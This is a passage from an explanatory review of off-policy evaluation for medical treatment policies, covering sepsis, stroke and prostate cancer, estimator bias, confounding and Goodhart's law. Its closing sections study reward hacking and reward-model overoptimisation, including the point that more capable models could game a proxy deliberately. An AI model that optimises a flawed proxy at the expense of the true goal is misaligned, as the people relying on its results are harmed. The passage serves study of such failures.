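| WIS with a variance penalty | 77.3 ± 14.6 | 15.7 ± 14.3 |
| WIS with a minimum logging probability | 77.0 ± 13.8 | 16.1 ± 13.6 |
| BCQ, a value-based method | 13.6 ± 0.2 | 80.5 ± 1.4 |
| PQL, a pessimistic value-based method | 19.6 ± 5.7 | 74.5 ± 6.2 |

The validation scores of the two importance-sampling baselines were about 16 points too high on average, but the standard errors are almost as large as the averages. Four runs with almost no inflation and one inflated by about 73 points would give the same pattern. The results are therefore better evidence that such failures can happen than that they typically inflate scores by 16 points. Liu and colleagues also used validation scores to choose training settings, so this selection may account for part of the inflation. The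 minimum logging probability had little effect because the simulated logging policy never gave either action a probability below 0.15.

PQL outperformed POELA in one version of the simulator, where Liu and colleagues added enough information about each patient to predict the next month without the earlier history. PQL reached 100 and POELA 89.5. In that version, POELA's validation score was 5.1 points too high, while the scores of the two importance-sampling baselines were 24.9 and 30.8 points too high.

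They also trained policies on records of 14,971 intensive-care patients with sepsis, selected in the same way as for an earlier sepsis policy, the AI Clinician. On a separate test set, POELA's estimated survival rate was 92.3 percent, compared with 86.9 percent for WIS with a variance penalty and 81.1 percent for the doctors. There was no simulator to check these figures against. The 92.3 percent is itself a WIS estimate, with capped weights and an ESS of 437 among 2,995 patients, so it may contain the same kind of bias the paper describes.

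The training weights show how much the policies avoided the deaths in the records. About 19 percent of the test patients died under the doctors' care. In the training data, patients who died received 2.8 percent of the total weight under POELA's policy and 0.3 percent under the policy trained on WIS with a variance penalty. Because the only outcomes are survival and death, these shares correspond to training scores of 97.2 and 99.7 percent. Liu and colleagues point out that a good policy should give some deaths little weight because it would have prevented them, so a low share alone doesn't show whether a policy would save lives or only avoids the patients who died.

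Liu and colleagues considered only policies with an ESS of at least 200 on the validation set. When they dropped that condition, PQL had the highest test score, 96.3 percent, with an ESS of 1.27. A minimum ESS rules out such cases, but the withholding policy in the 100-patient example shows why it isn't enough.

### When the doctors' probabilities are estimates

If researchers use the same model of the doctors' action probabilities to score both datasets, its mistakes affect both scores. Suppose the model understates the doctors' probability of every action the new policy favours by enough to make each ratio 10 percent too large. After 13 decisions, a patient whose treatment matches the policy throughout has a weight about 3.5 times too large. WIS cancels an error that multiplies every weight by the same factor, but not one that differs between patients who lived and patients who died.

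Liu and colleagues repeated the tumour test with estimated logging probabilities. When they modelled the logging policy with a simple neural network, the average inflation of the validation score rose from 15.7 to 43.0 points for WIS with a variance penalty, and from 16.1 to 31.4 for WIS with a minimum logging probability. With a recurrent network, which can use information from earlier months, both returned to about 16. POELA's inflation stayed within two points of zero in all three versions of the test.

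In the sepsis data, POELA's test score was 92.3 percent when the model of the doctors averaged over the 100 most similar patients, 88.8 percent when it was a recurrent network, and 86.4 percent when it was a simple network. The estimated gain over the doctors fell from 11.2 points with the first model to 5.3 with the last. Liu and colleagues also retrained the policy each time, so the change comes partly from different policies and partly from different scoring.

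Fitting the model of the doctors on separate records doesn't necessarily help. Hanna and colleagues got more accurate results by using an estimated logging policy, but the gain disappeared when they estimated it from records other than the ones they were scoring. Their results concern policies fixed in advance. In one simulated robot task, their estimate of a policy's value also depended on how long they fitted the model. It was too high early on, when the model gave the recorded actions too little probability, and too low once the model began to overfit.

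### Causes missing from the records

The bias can persist even with unlimited data and a perfect model of the recorded decisions. Suppose the patients in a group look identical in the records, but half of them are sicker in a way that only the doctor can see. Doctors give an aggressive treatment to 80 percent of the sicker patients and 20 percent of the others. The treatment has no effect. With or without it, 50 percent of the sicker patients and 90 percent of the others survive, so the overall survival rate is 70 percent under every policy.

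Of the treated patients, 80 percent are the sicker kind and 58 percent survive. Of the untreated patients, 82 percent survive. A policy that never treats patients therefore gets an estimate of 82 percent, an apparent gain of 12 points over the doctors. Held-out patients from the same hospital also give 82 percent, because the same doctors chose their treatments in the same way. The mean weight is about 1 and the ESS is about half the number of patients, so neither check gives a warning. IS, WIS, DR and fitted Q evaluation (FQE) all converge to the same wrong number.

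This is *confounding*, a false association between treatment and outcome caused by something that influences both. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) distinguishes two probability distributions. The records give the distribution of outcomes among patients who *received* a treatment, written p(y | x, a), but a policy's value depends on the distribution if patients were *assigned* that treatment, p(y | x, do(a)). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that when there are several decisions, the bias passes from later steps to earlier ones and can grow with the number of steps.

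The sepsis data of Nanayakkara and colleagues contain a likely example. Their trained policies consistently recommended vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients close to death. Doctors gave them to only about 40 percent of these patients, and far less often in the last ten hours. Families often decide with the doctor to stop extraordinary measures, but the training data didn't include those decisions. These decisions lead to both less treatment and death, so vasopressors may look more effective in the records than they are.

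A *sensitivity analysis* measures how far an unrecorded cause could move the estimate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which the researcher sets a limit on the cause's influence and calculates every policy value consistent with that limit. In the example above, researchers might assume that the doctors' true probability of giving the treatment was between 20 and 80 percent for every patient. The correct weight of an untreated patient is then between 1.25 and 5. Giving the deaths the largest weight and the survivors the smallest yields a WIS estimate of 53 percent, and the reverse yields 95 percent. This range includes the true value of 70 percent, but it is too wide to show whether the policy is better than the doctors. It also depends on a limit that researchers can't confirm from the records.

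### An apparent improvement in stroke care

In the stroke study by Rhee, an apparent improvement disappeared when the analysis adjusted for how ill patients were at the start. The study covered 44,894 patients admitted to 20 large hospitals after treatment guidelines changed in 2018. The policies used 421 recorded features to choose among six options for preventing another stroke, once during the acute phase and once at discharge. The main outcome was the patient's score after three months on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death.

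The effective sample size of 93.6 patients was too small for importance sampling, and the largest single weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Rhee ran FQE with five-fold cross-validation, repeated three times. A doubly robust estimate with its weights capped at 10 differed from the FQE estimate by 0.055, about eight times FQE's estimated gain. The value functions used in training were even less reliable. Across about 450 training runs, they estimated gains 5 to 131 times as large as FQE's.

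A preliminary comparison of five families of training methods with the same reward found no evidence of improvement. The main analysis used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the predicted values of actions the records don't support. With a standard reward based on the three-month outcome, the trained policy appeared slightly better than the doctors. Adding a penalty to the reward when patients got worse within 72 hours strengthened the result.

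Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's outcome from 743 features that excluded treatment, using cross-fitting so that the patient's own outcome did not influence the prediction. The adjusted reward was how much better or worse the patient did than predicted. In the table, a gain of 0.167 equals one point on the Rankin scale.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
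|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| With penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Three-month outcome, adjusted | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Adjusted outcome, unadjusted penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Adjusted outcome and penalty | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
| One-year outcome | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
| One-year outcome, adjusted | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

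The strongest three-month result, +0.0101, had a p-value of 0.0002 and would have remained significant after correcting for the study's 14 reward designs. It had also passed a check for unrecorded causes, the E-value, which measures how strongly such a cause would have to be related to both treatment and outcome to account for the result. Rhee argues that the E-value did not reveal the problem because the bias came from *recorded* severity, which affected the reward. Adjusting both parts of the reward reduced the gain to +0.0025, which is not distinguishable from zero. The one-year gain, based on 35,744 of the patients, disappeared.

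Subtracting a prediction based only on a patient's initial condition lowers every policy's value by the same average amount, so with a perfect estimator it couldn't change the gain of one fixed policy over another. But Rhee trained a new policy for each reward, and the adjusted three-month reward also left out a penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. The value function may have confused severity with the effects of treatment, or the 421 features may have left out information about severity that the 743 contained. Neither version of the one-year reward had the penalty or bonus, so that comparison is cleaner. The results show that the apparent gain depended on the reward's design, which is enough to undermine it, but they don't isolate a single cause.

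The adjustment may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27 percent of a treatment effect by Rhee's estimate. Restoring that much would raise the three-month figure from +0.0033 to about +0.0045, which is less than 3 percent of a Rankin point. The study could not rule out effects that small. Analyses without a sequential policy gave similar results. The apparent benefit of statins fell by 75 percent after adjustment, and no treatment comparison showed a significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes.

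A policy may have had little to improve. Doctors at these hospitals already followed the guidelines closely, and 98 percent of the recorded features barely changed between the two decisions. Rhee, the only author, works for a medical AI company, and nobody has yet repeated the analysis in another registry.

### Using one validation set many times

Researchers often use a validation set to choose training settings, such as the weight cap or the strength of a penalty, and then report the validation score of the policy they chose. Because the same scores were used to make the choice, the optimizer's curse applies to the reported score, even with an unbiased estimator.

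*Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning* (2024) compared validation scores from plain IS with true values during an automated search that used earlier scores to pick the next settings. In one experiment, the validation score rose greatly while the true value did not improve. In another, where the logging policy was already much better than random, the search ended with a policy significantly worse than the logging policy, although its validation score had improved substantially. Random search and DR estimates gave similar results.

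A third dataset, used once after all choices are final, removes the inflation that comes from choosing among validation scores, but not the estimator's bias. If researchers use WIS on a validation set of 100 patients to choose between withholding treatment and treating everyone in the earlier example, they will choose withholding 60.5 percent of the time. On a fresh test set of 100 patients, withholding will then get an average WIS score of 0.45, although its true value is 0.

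## Sepsis treatment policies judged by off-policy estimates

Researchers usually judge sepsis treatment policies by off-policy estimates because, as Gottesman and colleagues say, testing a policy on patients requires prior evidence that it may be better than current practice. Success is hard to measure quickly in sepsis, since death may come days after the decisions that contributed to it, and a policy that keeps blood pressure on target won't necessarily save more patients.

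### The AI Clinician

The best-known of these policies is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018). They developed it on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from eRI, a database from 128 American hospitals. They described each patient every four hours with 48 variables and grouped these descriptions into 750 clusters, which served as the states. The 25 actions were the combinations of five dose levels of intravenous fluids and five of vasopressors. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not, with a discount of 0.99 per step.

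The program used the records to estimate how likely each action was to move a patient from one state to another. It then calculated the policy with the highest value under this table of probabilities, which works like a simple simulator. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 candidate policies from different clusterings and chose one by its WIS score.

| Stage | Data | Quantity that decided or was reported |
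|---|---|---|
| Training each candidate | 80 percent of MIMIC-III | Value in the estimated table of probabilities |
| Choosing among 500 candidates | The other 20 percent | Lower confidence limit of the WIS estimate |
| Headline result | eRI | WIS estimate |

The policy was chosen without the eRI data, so chance errors that favoured the winning candidate in the Boston data don't inflate the headline result. But WIS was used both to choose the policy and to calculate the headline result, so any bias in WIS that favoured the winner could recur in the other hospitals.

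In eRI, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. If a stay lasts about 13 steps, as in the data of Gottesman and colleagues, a policy that saved every patient would score about 88 after discounting. On that scale, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 18 percent and the AI Clinician's 84.5 to about 2 percent. It is hard to believe that changing the doses of two treatments already in use would prevent nearly nine in ten deaths.

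### Four estimators on the same patients

The 2018 study by Gottesman and colleagues is still one of the most detailed criticisms of this kind of evaluation. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the AI Clinician's five authors, also worked on it. Its design was very similar to the AI Clinician's, also with 750 states. The researchers split the MIMIC-III patients at random 50 times, each time training a policy on 80 percent of them and scoring it on the rest.

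The study compared four importance-sampling methods. One was *per-decision importance sampling* (PDIS), which multiplies each reward only by the importance ratios for the decisions made up to that point. Another was doubly robust (DR) estimation. The other two, WPDIS and WDR, are weighted versions of these that divide by the sum of the weights.

Any policy's true value must lie between −100 and 100, yet the two unweighted methods gave estimates many orders of magnitude outside that range. The weighted methods gave believable estimates, but Gottesman and colleagues warn that such wild unweighted estimates are a reason to doubt the weighted ones too, since both use the same sparse data.

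They also calculated each policy's value in a model fitted to the training data, and it came to about 70. The AI Clinician's training maximised this kind of quantity. With the study's discount of 0.95 and average stay of 13 steps, the doctors' policy was worth about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would be worth only about 50. To reach 70, a policy would have to save everyone and cut the average stay to about seven steps.

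Which policy looked best depended on the estimator. Under WDR, the trained policy seemed to do better than the doctors, but WDR uses the same overoptimistic model to reduce its variance. Under WPDIS, which uses no model, that advantage disappeared, and a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored highest. That policy's estimate is based only on patients who received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with.

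The trained policy's estimate also depended on unusual patients. Those with a non-zero weight stayed for only 3.7 steps on average, so the estimate is weak evidence of how the policy would manage a long illness. Some trained policies recommended minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so training favored minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely tried.

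Clustering also adds variation. Gottesman and colleagues trained policies on 100 clusters from five random starting points, and four of the policies agreed with the first on only 26 percent of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14 percent. So when researchers build hundreds of candidate policies from different clusterings, the candidates may recommend very different treatments, and the researchers have to choose between them using a noisy estimate.

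### Lower mortality when doses match

Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality in eRI was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations. This seems to support the policy without relying on importance weights. Other studies had presented similar evidence by plotting mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual doses. The plot is typically U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the difference is zero.

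Gottesman and colleagues drew this graph for their own trained policy and got the expected U-shape. They also got U-shapes for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

The curve for the never-treat policy reflects the higher doses that sicker patients receive. The other curves resemble it because of how the researchers defined the dose levels. Each of the four non-zero levels covered a quarter of the non-zero doses, and most doses were small. Every level except the highest was therefore close to zero on the scale of the graph, so a patient who received very little appeared to match almost any policy. Gottesman and colleagues recommend avoiding the method. They tested their own policy rather than the AI Clinician, but their test shows that mortality can be lowest where doses match even if the policy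 is not good.

### Criticism from outside

Jeter, Josef and colleagues answered the AI Clinician paper in 2019 with *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, which examined the treatments recommended for individual patients. They objected, among other things, that four-hour steps are too coarse to capture rapid changes in a patient's condition. If blood pressure collapses and a doctor responds within the same four hours, the combined record may not show which came first.

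The same year, Komorowski and colleagues responded to several reviews of the work with *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, which explains their methods at greater length but adds no test on patients.

Most later studies kept the four-hour step. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier studies, 11 of which used four-hour steps, one of them alongside hourly steps. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours using 18,377 stays from MIMIC-III. They chose policies by WIS on validation data, subject to a minimum ESS, and scored the chosen policies on a separate test set with both WIS and fitted Q evaluation (FQE).

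Sun and Tang's validation results show why a minimum ESS was necessary. A score of 100 means that everyone survives, and WIS was close to 100 for the candidates with the smallest ESS and fell as ESS rose. The doctors' own score was 94.09. For one group of policies, Sun and Tang used the same model of the doctors for training and scoring. Every set of candidates in this group included some that beat the doctors on the validation data, but 6 of the 16 policies they chose from the group had a WIS score below 94.09 on the test set.

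Step length made less difference than one might expect from Jeter and colleagues' objection. Policies trained with one- or two-hour steps tended to score better than coarser policies on data divided into short steps, but about the same on data divided into four-hour steps. All these comparisons rely on off-policy estimates, and Sun and Tang acknowledge that setting the minimum ESS by hand could skew the results.

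In *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination* (2024), a position paper, Luo, Pan and colleagues raised a broader objection to research on dynamic treatment regimes, which are policies for a series of treatment decisions. Many studies, they argued, leave out simple baselines, such as random policies or models trained to imitate doctors. They ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset. The performance of trained policies varied greatly with the metric and reward, and random policies sometimes scored higher.

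A high score for a random policy suggests that the evaluation doesn't distinguish good treatment from bad. This is easy to miss when a study compares its trained policy only with the doctors' decisions.

### When to start vasopressin

A policy that makes a narrower decision has less room to depart from the recorded treatments. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a rule for when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. They trained it on hourly records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, using a reward that combined short-term and hospital outcomes. They scored the rule with WIS on 628 other Californian patients and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals in three external datasets.

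In the external data, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87 percent of patients, while doctors had started it in 31 percent. The rule's WIS estimate exceeded the doctors' by 31 reward points, with a 95 percent interval from 15 to 52. In a second analysis, which adjusted for recorded differences between patients, those whose treatment had followed the rule had 19 percent lower odds of dying in hospital than those whose treatment had not.

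This is much stronger outside validation than most sepsis policies have had, and the adjustment makes the second analysis more informative than a U-shaped graph. Both analyses still depend on the records containing the doctors' reasons. Doctors tend to add vasopressin for sicker patients, so unrecorded severity would probably make the rule look worse than it is. But they may also withhold it from patients they don't expect to recover, which would make the rule look better. Data from more hospitals won't correct either bias if doctors everywhere reason similarly.

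Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in septic shock, VASST in 2008 and VANISH in 2016, found no significant reduction in deaths. These results are a reason for caution about a large estimated benefit, but they don't refute this rule because neither trial tested it.

### A language model that proposes treatments

Two studies from 2026 use language models to choose among the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate doctors. At each step, their system samples eight proposals from the model. A separate value function, trained on patients' outcomes, then picks the proposal with the highest predicted value, favoring those on which its two internal estimates roughly agree.

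The policy therefore maximises the value function's prediction, but only over treatments that the imitation model proposes. To score the policy, Pei and colleagues fitted new value functions with FQE and combined them with importance weights in a weighted doubly robust estimate on 500 held-out MIMIC-III patients. The value functions used to choose treatments and to score the policy were separate, but they were trained on the same patients, so they could make similar mistakes about rare treatments.

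The policy's doubly robust estimate was 0.214 higher than the doctors' on a scale from −1 to 1 (95 percent interval 0.091 to 0.300). Given the study's discount and average stay, this gain is equivalent to about 12 fewer deaths per hundred patients, in a group where 15 per hundred died. The gain from fitted Q evaluation (FQE) alone is equivalent to about six fewer. Pei and colleagues say that their figures should not be read as changes in mortality. This caution is warranted because the effective sample size (ESS) was only 1.9 out of 500, with one patient accounting for two thirds of the total weight.

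A cap on the ratio at each step changed 47 percent of the ratios, but the estimate was almost the same without it (0.877 instead of 0.881). A version of the policy without the preference for agreement scored 1.022, which is higher than any policy's true value can be.

The doubly robust and FQE estimates use the same fitted value functions, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. The two estimates disagreed badly for other policies. For example, a policy that chose actions at random scored 0.40 on FQE but −1.50 on the doubly robust estimate, which is below the lowest possible value.

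Pei and colleagues also tested the system on 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, keeping the language model unchanged and refitting the other components there. To make the estimates more reliable, they mixed each policy with the doctors' policy until enough patients contributed meaningfully to the estimate. The estimated gain was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Less inflation in the estimate could explain the smaller gain, but so could the mixing, the sicker patients, or the narrower choice of treatments, which left out fluids.

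### A language model trained in a simulator

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SepsisAgent, which proposes treatments, checks their predicted effects in a simulator learned from patient records, and then chooses a dose. In its final stage of training, SepsisAgent treats simulated patients. It earns rewards for survival and for improvements in organ function and lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, and loses reward for breaking treatment guidelines.

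Wu and colleagues scored the policy on 725 held-out stays from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, by reweighting real records. The training target and the main scores therefore came from different methods. But guideline adherence was both a training target and a reported result. The rate of unsafe doses was a more independent check, because training never used the rules that define an unsafe dose.

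| Policy | DR | WIS | WPDIS | Followed guidelines | Unsafe doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 5.06 | 5.27 | 10.82 | 94.8% | 0.54% |
| AI Clinician method | 5.98 | 9.94 | 9.88 | 87.2% | 2.87% |
| SepsisAgent's language model before training | 7.79 | 7.34 | 18.76 | 78.0% | 2.75% |
| SepsisAgent | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 | 98.0% | 0.22% |

SepsisAgent has the best figures in every column, but the third row makes the value estimates hard to trust. A small general-purpose language model with no sepsis training scored higher than the doctors on all three estimates, although it gave unsafe doses five times as often. Pei and colleagues tested a closely related model, also without further training, and found it far worse than the doctors, with a doubly robust estimate of 0.18 against the doctors' 0.67. The two studies used different rewards and prompts, but at least one of their comparisons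 with doctors is probably wrong.

The WPDIS formula in Wu and colleagues' study can overstate the average reward per patient, because it averages each step's rewards over only the patients still in intensive care and then adds up the averages. Suppose two patients survive, one leaving after one step and the other after two, and each earns a reward of 1 on leaving. The average reward per patient is 1, but the formula gives 1/2 + 1/1 = 1.5. This probably explains why the doctors score 10.82 on WPDIS but only 5.27 on WIS. Pei and colleagues avoid the problem by counting every patient at every step.

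Wu and colleagues also scored SepsisAgent on 2,862 stays from MIMIC-III, where it again beat the doctors on all three estimates. They call this a test on out-of-distribution data, but it is weaker than a test in a new hospital because both databases come from the same Boston hospital and cover overlapping years. In both datasets, the AI Clinician method scored above the doctors on DR and WIS but below them on WPDIS.

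### How many patients carry the estimates

Wu and colleagues report these scores without effective sample sizes or intervals. The effective sample sizes reported in other intensive care studies range from a tiny fraction of the sample to most of it.

| Policy | Patients or stays scored | ESS |
|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues, trained policy | 3,855 | 25 with a non-zero weight |
| Liu and colleagues, eligible actions | 2,995 | 437 |
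| Sun and Tang, 32 chosen policies | About 2,760 | 2.2 to 431 |
| Pei and colleagues, language-model policy | 500 | 1.9 |
| Pei and colleagues, numerical imitation of doctors | 500 | 2.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, low blood pressure | About 1,000 per resample | 705 to 785 |

The numerical imitation policy was trained only to copy doctors, yet its ESS was 2.5, because small differences between its probabilities and the doctors' estimated probabilities multiplied over the stay. A tiny ESS therefore means that reweighting the records can hardly test a policy; it doesn't prove that the policy is reckless. Pei and colleagues also cite a study by Lee and colleagues (2024) with an ESS of 3.3 out of 2,531 admissions.

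The last row of the table comes from *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which studied low blood pressure in general rather than sepsis alone. Its policy gives advice only in 19 kinds of situation where doctors had treated similar patients differently, and follows usual practice everywhere else. It chooses whether to give fluids, vasopressors, both or neither, but doesn't set doses. A patient's importance weight therefore changes at only a few decisions, which keeps the ESS high.

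The restriction also makes the policy short enough for doctors to read. Zhang and colleagues trained three versions with different rewards, and all three had higher WIS estimates than current practice. On inspection, two of the three recommended no treatment for the patients with the lowest blood pressure. Doctors may have considered these patients beyond saving, and the program may have learned that treatment made little difference. Zhang and colleagues flagged the advice for further investigation and warned that a good off-policy estimate doesn't guarantee that a policy is effective or even safe.

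None of these studies assigned patients to treatment guided by a policy and compared their outcomes with those of other patients. The vasopressin rule has the widest outside validation, but that validation also relied on patient records. Pei and colleagues say their system would need prospective evaluation before clinical use, and Wu and colleagues do not intend SepsisAgent for direct use on patients.

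## Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes the target

An off-policy estimate that accurately measures a policy fixed in advance can be a poor measure of a policy trained to maximise it. Economists and social scientists described the same pattern in public policy decades ago, and it is now commonly called Goodhart's law.

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. In the wording that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on the auditing of British universities. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the law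 in 1996 and Strathern with popularising it.

The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics in the 1970s. He warned that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor.

### Four forms and their off-policy counterparts

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The definitions below follow the summary in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), and the last column gives the most similar error in off-policy estimates.

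| Form | What goes wrong | Off-policy counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy differs from the goal, and choosing a high proxy also selects for the difference | The optimizer's curse |
| Extremal | The relationship between proxy and goal is different at extreme values | Estimates for policies or actions that the records barely cover |
| Causal | Proxy and goal are correlated, but changing one does not change the other | Confounding |
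| Adversarial | Someone games the proxy | None, if the estimator and records are fixed |

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the regressional form with the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height is only partly related to skill, so the tallest players are usually less exceptional in skill than in height. Likewise, the highest-scoring of the 1,000 policies was less exceptional in true value than in score. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest form to beat, because a Bayesian correction such as shrinkage deals with it.

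Shrinkage helps much less with the extremal form, where the search reaches cases that behave differently from the ones the analyst knows. A learned value function can fail this way on a treatment nobody received, and a prior based on ordinary policies does not reveal the failure.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal form with a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score an AI system's answers. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, the reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. The earlier confounding example has the same structure, since withholding an ineffective treatment raised the estimate without saving anyone.

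The adversarial form of Goodhart's law does not match this case. The training program only searches for a high number, and neither the records nor the formula reacts to the search, so a policy that repeats the log or avoids recorded deaths is not cheating, though it may look that way. The adversarial form would match if a hospital paid a company according to a published estimator and let the company choose which records to submit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also leaves this form out of its results, because its models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and warns that its findings may not hold for models that are.

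### A proxy that is wrong without any estimation error

Off-policy errors are errors in estimating V, the average of whatever reward the researchers wrote down. That reward may itself be a poor proxy for what they care about. If G is the value a policy would have under the reward they should have written down, then

V̂(π) = G(π) + [V(π) − G(π)] + b(π) + e(π)

Neither more records nor a better estimator affects the bracket. Inflation, which compares V̂ with V, doesn't include it either.

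A simulated cancer treatment isolates this problem because running a policy in the simulator directly measures its value there. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains policies that decide each month whether to give the drug abiraterone to patients with advanced prostate cancer. Continuous treatment eliminates the drug-sensitive cancer cells and leaves the resistant ones to grow without competition. *Adaptive therapy* pauses the drug so that sensitive cells can recover and hold back the resistant ones. An existing rule, AT50, pauses treatment when PSA, a blood marker of the amount of cancer, falls below half its pretreatment level, and resumes treatment when PSA returns to the full pretreatment level.

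The score was the number of months before the cancer progressed, capped at 65. Every policy had to give the drug in the first month and whenever PSA was at or above its pretreatment level. In the main analysis, progression meant that the tumour was at least 20 percent larger than before treatment, whether or not the patient was receiving the drug. Xie and colleagues also tried a narrower definition from research on a different treatment, which counts progression only if the tumour is above that threshold and still growing after a month on the drug.

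| Policy | Months, if growth during breaks counts | Months, if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.81 | 15.81 |
| AT50 | 29.58 | 52.60 |
| Policy trained on the definition in use | 50.35 | 53.79 |

These are averages over 1,000 virtual patients. Under the narrower definition, a rule that withheld the drug whenever permitted also scored 53.79 months. All three training runs gave exactly that figure, so training had found nothing better than withholding. AT50 makes the same decisions under both definitions, but its score differs by 23 months between them, which is more than its advantage over continuous treatment in the main analysis.

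Simulating more patients would not reveal the fault, because finding it takes medical judgement. Xie and colleagues prove that a policy trained on enough simulated patients does nearly as well as possible on new patients from the same population, but the proof takes the reward as given. The narrower definition has some justification, since a tumour that grows during a break may still respond when treatment resumes, but Xie and colleagues reject it because it ignores a tumour burden that would count as progression in a patient on the drug.

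Counting growth during breaks fixed only this fault. When the PSA readings had random errors of up to about 20 percent, the score of the policy trained on exact readings fell from 50.35 months to 32.96. A policy trained with such errors scored 44.49 months.

### Can a proxy be safe to maximise?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Switching to the policy that the proxy prefers then lowers the true value. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy never lowers the true value.

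Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot never acts at random, but hackable if it can. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.6 and nothing else scores 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleaning the kitchen scores only 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward.

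Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If policies may use any probabilities, an unhackable proxy either ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The argument is simplest for policies that can make a random choice at the start and stick to it:

1. Suppose the proxy and the true reward never reverse each other, and neither is constant. Some policy is then best under both, and some policy is worst under both.
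2. Follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, both values rise in proportion.
3. Take any other policy. One mixture, with λ = α, has the same true value, and one, with λ = β, has the same proxy value.
4. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than this policy on one measure and worse on the other, which is a reversal. So α = β for every policy, and the two rewards give the same ranking.

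The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy. It no longer holds for a finite set of policies, because some safe and non-trivial proxy always exists for such a set, although researchers would need to know a good deal about the true reward to find it.

The theorem also applies to importance sampling. For a single decision, the IS estimate of a policy is its value under an artificial reward, which equals rᵢ / π₀(aᵢ | sᵢ) for each recorded action and zero for any other. Training can raise the estimate while lowering the true value unless this artificial reward ranks all policies correctly, which is very unlikely because real records contain chance errors.

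Training may never find the bad pair of policies that the theorem proves to exist, so Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across a way to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would rank such a policy too low. They also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which flawed proxies led to worse true results in five of nine settings.

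### Why the true value can rise and then fall

When a proxy fails, the true value often improves before it declines. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps discounted. In a finite problem, the possible lists of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy's value depends on how far it lies in that direction.

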